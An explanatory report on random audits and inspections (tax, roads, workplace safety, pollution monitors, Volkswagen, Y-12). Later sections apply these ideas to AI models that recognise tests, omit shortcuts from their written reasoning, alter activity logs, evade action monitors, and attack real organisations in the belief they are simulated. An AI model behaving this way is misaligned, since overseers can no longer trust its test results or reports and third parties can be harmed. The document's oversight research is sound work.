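How thorough an audit feels may matter as well. In 2023, about 85% of American audits of individuals were done by post, whereas in the 1990s more than 80% were face to face. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) reports that a postal audit costs the tax office about $564, compared with $6,418 for a face-to-face one. But most people who have had a postal audit say in surveys that they have never been audited, and 40% don't reply to the letters. An audit is unlikely to deter someone who hasn't noticed it.

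The researchers compared about 17,000 audited self-employed taxpayers with 360,000 unaudited ones. People reported more tax after a face-to-face audit, regardless of when it took place. If it began before they filed their next return, they reported about $2,500 more over two years. After a postal audit that began before the next return, they reported slightly less, by $71 in the first year and $127 in the second. But when the postal audit began after the next return, they later reported about $1,294 more in a year.

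Given that last figure, late postal audits look like good value, since they cost less than a tenth as much as a meeting. Nobody knows why early ones reduce compliance. The researchers ruled out differences in the tax issues that the audits covered, and suspect a psychological cause. About half of all postal audits start early, so a tax office that did more postal audits because they are the cheapest kind could reduce compliance among many of the people it checked.

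### Evasion that auditors miss

The random audits in these studies count only what auditors find, and some people pay professionals to make sure auditors find nothing. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examined 105,167 random audits of American returns for 2006 to 2013. The auditors found that people had left out 4% of all income, but less than 1% among the richest 0.01%.

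The rich may be more honest, but other records suggest that the auditors missed a lot. Between 2009 and 2012, the US tax authority, the IRS, ran campaigns in which people disclosed hidden foreign accounts. The very rich were heavily overrepresented among those who came forward, and random audits had rarely detected such accounts even when the people audited had them. Auditors also tended not to examine private businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. When the IRS separately audited a small random sample of one type of these businesses, it found they had left out about 20% of their net income. This was five times as much business income as the ordinary random audits had found missing.

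Correcting for this involves a good deal of guesswork. On the uncorrected figures, the top 1% accounted for 11.4% of unreported income. Guyton and colleagues estimate that the true share was between 9 and 33 percentage points higher, depending on the assumptions. In a 2021 version, they had put unreported income at 7% of true income for the bottom half and more than 20% for the top 1%. In the later version, they take more care to blame the audit procedures of the time and say that random selection need not have this weakness. Random selection determines only who is audited, and these auditors lacked the information and specialist staff to find the income that had gone unreported.

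More audits can even make the problem worse. Guyton and colleagues point out that hiding income well has a fixed cost, such as a lawyer's fee, and becomes more attractive as the risk of detection rises. In an invented example, the penalty is the plumber's 1.5 times the unpaid tax, and a lawyer charges £5,000 to cut the risk of detection to 5%. If the risk is otherwise 10%, the lawyer saves an evader an average of 12.5p for every pound of tax evaded, so the fee is worth paying only for someone evading more than £40,000. If the tax office increases audits until the risk is 30%, the saving rises to 62.5p a pound, and the fee is worth paying for anyone evading more than £8,000. Random audits would then find less evasion partly because more of it was well hidden.

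(The figures come from the deterrence condition. Each pound of evaded tax gains 1 − 2.5 × the risk of detection, so cutting the risk from 10% to 5% adds 2.5 × 0.05, or 12.5p.)

### Roads in Indonesia

In 2003 and 2004, the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with government money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some of the villages and had officials tell them before construction began that an audit was certain. He published the results in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007).

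To measure theft without relying on the government's auditors, Olken sent engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads. They estimated how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used, and combined this with a survey of local prices and wages to work out what each road should have cost. About 28% of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual audit rate, compared with about 19% in villages that expected an audit.

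Raising the audit probability from 4% to 100% removed only around a third of the missing money. Nobody should have stolen anything if every audit led to punishment, but the government's auditors mostly found faults in paperwork and seldom had evidence that would support a prosecution. In the deterrence condition, *p* had risen to 1, while *h* and the chance of a real penalty remained low. Officials also found a less visible way to benefit, as more of their relatives got jobs on the projects in villages that expected an audit.

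The experiment is still strong evidence that audits can work where corruption is common, and Olken calculated that they were worth their cost. The Indonesian villages, like the Danes who received letters, changed their behaviour because they expected an audit. The British study could not measure this effect because everyone in its comparison group knew that an audit was possible. The difference between its groups shows how an audit affects the person audited.

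### Inspections of dangerous workplaces

Safety inspectors usually go where someone has complained or been hurt, which makes their work hard to evaluate. A factory that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have fewer accidents the next, whether or not an inspector comes. Inspected factories may also remain more dangerous than others for reasons unrelated to inspections. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparison studies can therefore be highly inaccurate, even when researchers try to match similar workplaces.

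California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces later had about 9% fewer injuries, and their workers' compensation claims cost 26% less. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the researchers had found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the employers' ability to stay in business.

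The last finding is weaker than the first two. With 409 pairs, the study could have missed a small loss of jobs, and it doesn't show that inspections cost employers nothing. But the result makes it unlikely that inspections do the severe economic damage that critics of safety regulation often predict.

The study probably understates the effect of inspections, because employers in the comparison group knew they might be inspected too. It doesn't credit inspections with any accidents those employers prevented for that reason. If California had abolished inspections, injuries might have risen even at workplaces that had never been inspected.

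### What targeting adds

When an inspector can visit only some factories, choosing them at random seems wasteful. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, supports this. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of 960 plants. The regulator roughly doubled the number of inspections for a random half of the plants, and had to allocate the extra ones at random. Those plants became only slightly more likely to obey the pollution limits.

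The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors had chosen themselves. When the regulator used its own judgement, it visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

The threefold advantage comes from a model fitted to the experiment, which did not directly compare purely random inspections with purely targeted ones. The advantage also depends on the regulator knowing a lot about local plants and wanting to find the worst. Where inspectors take bribes, letting them choose which plants to visit may benefit the public much less.

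*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a programme in which OSHA, the American federal safety agency, listed workplaces with high injury rates and chose some of them at random for inspection. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of about 9%. The study then used machine learning to predict where inspections would do the most good. It estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

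The researchers could estimate this only because OSHA had picked some workplaces by lottery. If it had inspected every workplace at the top of its list and none below, nobody could have separated the effect of an inspection from the reasons for choosing that workplace, or tested a different targeting rule on the same records. The random inspections prevented fewer injuries than the best targeting would have, but they produced the data for improving the targeting.

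### What a random sample still adds

Tax offices use random audits in a similar way. The IRS scores every return for the risk of error, based on the results of random audits. According to Beer and colleagues, audits chosen by score recover much more money on average than random ones. If the scores were based only on targeted audits, their errors would tend to persist, because auditors would never look at the returns wrongly rated safe.

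In an invented example, a tax office receives 10,000 returns. It audits the 500 with the highest risk scores and finds 200 cheats. That 40% hit rate doesn't show how many cheats are among the other 9,500 returns, so the office also audits 500 of those at random and finds 25 cheats, or 5%. This suggests that there are about 475 cheats among the 9,500, and that the targeted audits caught only about 30% of the total. Allowing for chance, the 475 could be anywhere from about 300 to 700, but even 300 is more than the 200 cheats that the targeted audits found.

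Random audits give a reliable estimate only if the auditors examine everyone in the sample. In Britain, local teams never audited about a third of the people selected at random, mostly because they were too busy. Of those they audited, 36% had underpaid. If the teams skipped people regardless of how honest they seemed, 36% is a good estimate for all filers. But if everyone they skipped had paid in full, the true figure is only about 24%. With more than 34,000 completed audits, the error from chance is about half a percentage point, so the missing audits matter far more than the sample size. An overseer with too little time would do better to draw fewer cases and examine all of them.

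Random audits also mean that nobody is completely safe, which the British tax office gives as one of its reasons for them. Under a purely targeted system, people who learn which returns look harmless can make theirs look the same. But Britain carries out too few random audits to deter many people by themselves. At a rate of 0.04%, a filer can expect one about every 2,500 years, and the risk reduces the plumber's average gain from cheating by 10p in £100. At that rate, the audits must be useful mainly for the information they provide. To deter someone who has learnt to look harmless, the tax office would have to audit many more harmless-looking returns.

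Most random audits also fall on people who owe little or nothing. Of the British filers who had underpaid, 60% owed £1,000 or less and together accounted for only 9% of the missing money. The 4% who owed more than £10,000 accounted for over 42%. Since only 36% of filers had underpaid, about 14 in every 1,000 random audits would find one of these large debts. A small sample could easily contain none, and finding rarer faults takes far larger samples.

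An overseer can reduce this waste by selecting some kinds of cases more often than others. The IRS, for example, picks a larger share of high earners for its random audits. Suppose it audited one in ten of the rich and one in a thousand of everyone else. It could still estimate total evasion without bias by counting each audited return from a rich person ten times and every other audited return a thousand times. Everyone would still face some chance of an audit, and auditors would spend more of their time on returns where a single lie can lose the most tax.

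## Cars, factories and AI models that behave differently when tested

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the schedule for American air-pollution monitors before the year began, so anyone near a monitor could look up the days it would run. British taxpayers, by contrast, can't tell whether their return will be picked for a random audit this year.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

American counties that exceed a national limit on particle pollution face stricter rules for their factories and may eventually lose federal approval for road projects. Measuring particles is laborious because someone has to collect a filter from each site and analyse it in a laboratory. The EPA let many sites do this only every sixth day, which cost about $21,000 a year per site instead of $41,000 for daily measurement. It used a fixed cycle because random dates would have been harder to administer.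 A six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn, so the results should have been representative as long as nobody behaved differently on measurement days.

To find out whether anyone did, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used data from a NASA satellite that also covered the days when the monitors were off. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates the particles in the air from how much sunlight they block. Zou compared the air around the monitors on different days of the cycle from 2001 to 2013 and found 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, which is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

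The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another. The gap disappeared when a monitor closed, and there was none around monitors that ran every day. It is hard to explain all of this by anything other than the calendar.

In counties whose recent readings had come close to the limit, monitored days were more than 7% cleaner than the rest, but in the same counties after a spell of clean air the gap was almost zero. A gap of 1.6% hardly matters, because it makes the official average only about 1.3% too low, but a 7% gap makes it about 6% too low just when a county is at risk of breaking the limit.

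Local governments may have helped coordinate the cuts. They sometimes issue public warnings that ask people to pollute less, and in 346 cities and metropolitan areas these warnings were 10% more likely on monitored days. The gaps also tended to be large where many factories made wood products, an industry that often runs below capacity and so can presumably slow down for a day. But the satellite data don't show who cut back, and Zou's evidence on this is indirect.

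### Diesel cars and a mock attack

The date revealed when the air monitors were running, whereas Volkswagen's diesel cars responded to the test procedure itself. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. According to the agency's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which together closely matched the official test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

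A laboratory test puts every car through the same routine so that the results are comparable, but this also makes the routine easy for software to recognise. Testing more cars in the same way would only have produced more passes. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the EPA responded by adding tests designed to look for such software. The effect was also far larger than in Zou's study, probably because software can switch on a car's controls at once, whereas a city has to persuade thousands of people to pollute less.

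The Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee stores enriched uranium and dismantles weapons. On 26 June 2003 it staged four mock attacks to get realistic data for its security plan, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). Shortly beforehand, two guards were able to watch computer simulations of the attacks. The Inspector General called the results "tainted and unreliable" in a memorandum quoted in POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*. His inspectors were also told of improper conduct in tests going back to the mid-1980s.

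A drill can be a fair test even if the guards know it is a drill, but they mustn't know where the attackers will come from, because working that out is part of the test. The leak could also have made the plant less safe than having no test, since planners might have relied on the results when deciding how many guards it needed. Another leak occurred in 2012, when inspectors came to examine Y-12's security after a break-in, and Friedman (2012) investigated it in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*.

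### Suspecting a test and acting on the suspicion

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Developers can often see it because many models write out their reasoning before they act and sometimes mention tests there. But a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so evaluators need to know both how often a model suspects a test and whether the suspicion changes its behavior.

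There is plenty of evidence that AI models suspect they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examines new models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In 96% of runs of one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

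The 96% is like a screener's hit rate without her false alarm rate. If Mythos 5.2 also considered that it might be in a test during 90% of its real work, it would be hardly any better than chance at telling tests from work, with a sensitivity *d′* of about 0.5. If it did so in only 10% of its real work, *d′* would be about 3, and it could behave quite differently in the two settings. It could also consider that it might be in a test without believing that it was.

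Anthropic's November 2026 system card, which describes its safety tests of Mythos 5.2, uses a stricter measure. An investigator examines the model's internal activity in each test, and a second AI model scores how strongly that activity suggests awareness of a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means the awareness seems to have influenced a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the test records reached this score, up from 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

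The 43% therefore covers both suspicion and some influence on behaviour, as judged by the scoring model. cheema objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of this influence. The model might have refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, or taken a risk because it thought nothing was real. These are very different findings for an overseer, but the same percentage could include both.

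An experiment is more convincing because it can compare the same model with and without the suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic ran one on an earlier model, Mythos Preview. In about 29% of the main behavioural tests, the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised it was being tested, though its written reasoning didn't mention this. When Anthropic suppressed these signals, the model did somewhat worse on some measures of alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. The suspicion therefore probably improved its behaviour, but suppressing a signal inside a model may also disrupt other things.

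When OpenAI told its agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技. This is a change in behaviour, though not in itself misbehaviour. In separate work, OpenAI found that models reasoned more about feedback and oversight over the course of training, even in games. It regards such reasoning as harmless in itself but necessary for getting round a safeguard, and warns that it may not stay visible in what the models write.

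Training can also make a model look safer than it is. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from September 2025, describes a training method that greatly reduced scheming (covertly working against the developers' intentions), but part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the same kind of test because of better training or because they suspected they were being tested.

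Some evaluators have responded by drawing weaker conclusions from their tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for developers, found no serious misalignment in early tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded little from the result. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes this from Anthropic's system card.

An evaluator could still try to use such a test by counting only the runs in which the model expressed no suspicion. Suppose the evaluator sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs, which would normally put the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the model expressed suspicion in 96% of them, only 40 runs remain, and the upper limit rises to about 7%. Those 40 may also be unrepresentative, since a model is presumably least suspicious of the scenarios that offer the least temptation. In some of them, the model may have suspected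 a test without writing it down.

### When a penalty teaches silence

An evaluator who reads a model's reasoning depends on the model continuing to write things down, and Google found that a training mistake could discourage this. In one training run, it accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score without properly doing the task) to what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google avoids penalising a model's reasoning.

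Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. The number not mentioned in the written reasoning rose from 11 to 46, so someone who relied on that reasoning would have missed about four times as many.

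In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. It is less clear that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, because models can learn more of them during training anyway. This was also a small run that Google didn't use for any released model. Still, the drop is a good reason not to penalise a model for mentioning that it suspects a test, since it could stop mentioning this but still suspect one.

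Models may also come to need less written reasoning. UK AISI found that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) notes that these tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out on their own.

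### Making a test harder to recognise

One remedy is to build tests from real work. UK AISI made a test environment that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in the standard software the environment was based on. The researchers also ran tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code through the environment, and found that none of the models they tested could reliably tell the results from records of the real work.

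This is the most encouraging result here, because it measures whether models can tell a test from real use, and not just whether they suspect one. But it dates from April 2026, before Mythos 5.2, and newer models may be better at telling them apart. Realistic tasks also leave a harder problem, because ordinary work rarely gives an agent a chance to do something terrible. The tester has to add one, and the model may recognise it by how unlikely it is, as some airport screeners recognise a fake gun by where it is lying. UK AISI used a similar approach to test whether later models would sabotage safety research. The models didn't do so unprompted, but UK AISI says it can't rule out that they behaved differently because they suspected an evaluation.

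Unpredictable timing helps only when the timing is what gives the test away. Random dates would have worked well against the factories in Zou's study, unless someone leaked them. They would not have helped against Volkswagen's software, which recognised the test procedure on any date. At Y-12, an unannounced mock attack would still have failed as a test if the guards had seen the plan. A test given to an AI agent at a random point in its work can still look like a test.

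Choosing test days at random also helps less if the tested party controls the instrument, because pollution goes unrecorded on any day the monitor is off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) examined more than 1,300 American pollution monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that seemed to be shut down strategically.

Zou's preferred remedy is continuous monitoring, which leaves no unmonitored days. The equivalent for an AI agent is to record everything it does and search the records afterwards. This shows the overseer how the agent behaves in real work, which is what the overseer wants to know, and no one has to invent a test scenario. But any harm has already happened by the time the overseer searches, and it has to be found among a huge number of harmless records.

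In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. The scan missed a fourth case, which dated from January, mainly because it left out a set of records that it should have included. A better reviewer would not have fixed that. Anthropic found the fourth case in August and then searched about 481 million records, using a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search turned up the same four cases and no others as serious.

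Rein (2026) points out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents were easier to notice because they left plenty of evidence, but that records are useful only if the agent can't interfere with them. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents have already tried to alter records of their own activity, though the outside evaluator METR found no evidence that any had succeeded in tampering with their reasoning.

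Reviewing only a model's actions can miss a lot of misbehaviour. UK AISI tested whether models could leave a simulated restricted environment without alerting a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version of the test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused in 64% of runs. Of its attempts, 45% succeeded unnoticed, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Those successes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated actions, so this kind of review still works best against misbehaviour that takes many steps.

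### If a model suspects a test everywhere

An AI model's suspicion that it is being tested may be useful. A model that can never rule out a test might behave well all the time, much as a taxpayer may be honest because any return could be audited. Anthropic's published principles for Claude say that the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and that it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real."

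The condition for deterring tax evasion can be adapted to a model that is unsure whether it is being tested. Suppose the model gains *g* by misbehaving in real work and loses *F* by misbehaving in a test, and let *q* be its estimate of the chance that it is in a test. Misbehaving benefits the model on average only if (1 − *q*) × *g* is greater than *q* × *F*. If *q* is 90%, the gain has to be more than nine times the loss. Nobody has shown that models weigh gains and losses this way, but the formula helps show what the argument assumes.

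This reasoning assumes that *q*, the chance the model assigns to being tested, stays high in real work. If the model puts that chance at 90% in tests but 10% in real work, it expects to gain from misbehaving in real work whenever the benefit *g* is more than a ninth of the penalty *F*. This is the Volkswagen problem again, and a high rate of suspicion in tests does not rule it out. Getting away with misbehaving in a test could also lower *q* or the penalty the model expects, much as an audit that finds nothing may embolden a tax cheat.

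The argument also works only if *F* can outweigh *g*. An agent that could permanently escape control by misbehaving once might accept a large risk that the opportunity was fake. It might also expect failing a test to do it very little harm.

A more basic problem is that a model may behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that Mythos 5 had done this during a cybersecurity test with internet access. The model was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, but in 9 of 43 runs it took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into someone's software and pressured the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real harm resulted.

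In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. Testers can also create the false belief. In the four cases that Anthropic found in its own records, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

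Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. This weakens the argument that Mythos 5 was only doing its job by attacking a simulated target, and that its behaviour is therefore little evidence of how it would treat people it recognised as real. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

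## Deliberately wrong AI advice as a test of human reviewers

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes "reliance drills", in which an organisation occasionally makes an AI system give bad advice on purpose to see whether the people who check its work reject the advice. These are usually injected tests rather than drills, because the bad advice arrives during real work and the reviewers don't know which advice is bad.

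The purpose of giving reviewers deliberately wrong AI advice is to detect over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues call a user over-reliant when she tries to follow AI advice on a problem that she would solve more effectively on her own. By this definition, a driver who follows her satnav into a traffic jam is over-reliant if she would have avoided the jam without it, but not if she would have done no better.

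### One altered email in a thousand

Hunter and colleagues work through an example in which doctors use AI to draft replies to patients' emails. A doctor can edit each draft or send it unchanged, and a busy one may be tempted to send it without reading it properly. The proposed procedure has five steps.

The investigators first choose a mistake that isn't obvious but is serious enough that a doctor should reject the draft. Doctors usually give patients correct information, so any error that could harm a patient makes the draft worse than what the doctor would have written. The choice is harder when speed also matters, because a quick answer with a small flaw may be better than a slow, perfect one. In those cases, investigators can plant errors of varying severity and see which ones reviewers miss.

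A language model can write the errors. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o Mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to give a false answer with a short, convincing explanation. When they asked which heart condition causes a wide splitting of the second heart sound, it answered aortic stenosis, a narrowed valve, and added a plausible reason. Without the instruction, it usually gives the right answer, a hole between the heart's upper chambers.

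The second step is a risk assessment. An unannounced test in normal work is realistic but could hurt someone. Email is fairly safe, because most messages aren't urgent and the software can refuse to send an altered draft. Doctors could also suspend the tests when a reply is urgent. (A doctor who did this whenever she was busy would avoid being tested at the times when she is most likely to skim.)

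In the third step, the model adds a small piece of false medical information to about one email in a thousand. If the doctor tries to send it, the software flags her as potentially over-reliant. The investigators then check for harm, including whether doctors have started to distrust good drafts or switched to a chatbot their employer can't monitor. The last step is to correct the over-reliance, starting with a warning. Doctors who keep failing might take a course on checklists and guided reflection, and if many fail, the hospital could redesign the work or stop using the AI.

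### What a year of tests can show

A doctor who sends 50 emails a day sends 1,000 in 20 working days, so she would see an altered draft about once a month. If the software chooses drafts at random, she has a 37% chance of seeing none in those 20 days. In a year of 220 working days, she would see about 11.

Suppose she catches all 11. A doctor who catches only 76% of such errors would also do so in about one year in twenty, so the result doesn't rule out a fairly high miss rate. If she catches 9 of the 11, the 95% confidence interval for her hit rate runs from about 48% to 98%. Comparing doctors is just as hard, because in about one year in six, a doctor who catches 70% of errors would do at least as well as one who catches 90%.

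Hunter and colleagues count a drill as failed if the user misses any of its mistakes. A doctor with a 90% hit rate would have about a 69% chance each year of missing at least one of 11 altered drafts, so under this rule the hospital would flag most of its good doctors. At the European airport described earlier, the scores supported decisions about someone's job only after 159 fakes per person. A doctor tested 11 times a year would take more than 14 years to reach that number.

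The tests are much more informative about a whole hospital than about one doctor. A hospital with 200 doctors would get about 2,200 results a year, enough to measure their average hit rate to within about two percentage points. It could also see which kinds of error get through, without ranking anyone. Testing one email in a hundred would give each doctor about 110 results a year, but would cause ten times as many interruptions.

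One altered draft in a thousand is probably too few to keep doctors alert. Airports add fake threats to at least 1% of bags, and even that rate may be too low to overcome the prevalence effect. The email tests would therefore be more useful for measuring attention than for improving it.

They also don't quite measure over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it. A doctor who wrongly believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy would approve a draft that said so, but she would have made the same mistake without AI. The hospital needs to know what she would have written on her own. It could, for example, record her judgement before she sees the AI's. That is practical for a diagnosis, but for an email it would take up most of the time the draft saves.

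### A trial with medical students

Hunter and colleagues describe a trial that an organisation could run, though they report none of their own. At least 150 or so medical students would have an hour to answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. A third of them would work without AI and a third would get AI advice on every question. The rest would get the same advice, plus deliberately wrong advice on one or two extra questions that didn't count towards the score. These students would learn how they had done on the extra questions before continuing.

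The researchers would count the questions on which students without AI did better than students with it. If the group that had received the altered advice had fewer such questions, the drill would seem to have reduced over-reliance. If that group scored lower overall than the students with ordinary AI advice, the drill might have made people reject good advice. An optional fourth group would receive the altered advice but no feedback, which would show whether the feedback matters.

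Counting questions is noisy, though. With 50 students in each group, a difference of up to about 18 percentage points on a single question could easily be chance. Comparing the groups' average scores on all the questions where the ordinary advice was wrong would be more sensitive. The trial would also last only an hour, whereas a doctor might have to remember the lesson for a month before her next test.

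### Official advice to test reviewers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has suggested similar tests. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends building "awareness checkpoints" into a reviewer's work. These can be short questions about a scenario or simulated anomalies that the reviewer has to notice. The paper presents them as one option among several, along with outside audits and a second reviewer.

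EDPS gives airport threat projection as its example and credits it with preventing complacency. That is more than the evidence from airports supports.

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) launched a set of audit toolkits, including one on AI, in October 2024 (*New data protection audit framework launched*, 2024). The ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which reviewers are given deliberately wrong AI advice, to ensure that their input is meaningful. It lists these exercises as options to consider. Its ways to meet the ICO's expectations include logging every override and giving reviewers a manageable caseload, so an organisation could meet them without planting errors.

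The guidance's wording is also unclear. It describes exercises in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". The ICO may have meant that testers should supply misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees, which would be much like a reliance drill. But read literally, the sentence says that testers supply it after the reviewer has disagreed. For example, an official might overrule an AI system that wanted to reject a benefit claim, and a tester might then show her a false report supporting the rejection. This would test whether she sticks to a correct decision under pressure, which a reliance drill doesn't test.

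The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published with draft guidance on automated decisions, notes evidence that organisations are inconsistent in how they make human involvement meaningful. Clearer advice on this would be useful.

A reviewer can also notice an error and still not be free to correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. If a tester had planted a wrong category and asked advisers to report it through a special button, the advisers might have passed easily. Requiring the normal override procedure would have been a better test because it would also have exposed the managers' pressure.

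### What people learn from a machine's failures

Experiments on automation give some idea of whether planted errors would make reviewers more careful. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but they had to click to see each reading and had other tasks to do.

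The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it did not report two of the ten faults during training. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had seen the aid fail in training, 18% overlooked this fault, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning.

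When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the two groups did about equally well, with 18% and 22% overlooking it. The second group had apparently learned about as much from a single failure during the session as the first had from the training. But learning this in training is better in a job where the first failure could kill someone.

For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with hardly any difference between the groups. The training had taught them to watch for missing alarms, but not to question a diagnosis. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but watched the system no more closely when the aid reported nothing.

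The analysis included only 23 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern resembles that of the probe-trial experiments, where people improved only at finding the letters that the probes contained. A doctor who has seen several altered doses may become good at checking doses but still not notice when a draft leaves out an important warning.

EDPS cites this study when it says that exposure to failures in training can reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically. The training did so for the missed alarms, but it didn't help the students facing the wrong diagnosis. Someone who approves or rejects an AI system's recommendations is in the same position as those students.

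A later experiment is more encouraging for reliance drills, because the planted failure and the later one were of the same kind. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 students a similar task that ended with a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones. Half of the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Of those 44, 2 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44.

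After the early failure, the students' trust in the aid took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and even then they kept checking almost all of the relevant readings. However, the longest sessions were four half-hour blocks, so the study can't show whether they would keep checking through a month of faultless drafts. The students had also passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, so they knew what to look for once they were suspicious.

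Records of what a reviewer opened can be misleading. Of the 11 students who accepted the last wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. An employer who relied on the log would have concluded that they had checked the diagnosis properly, but their acceptance of the planted error showed that they hadn't taken in the readings.

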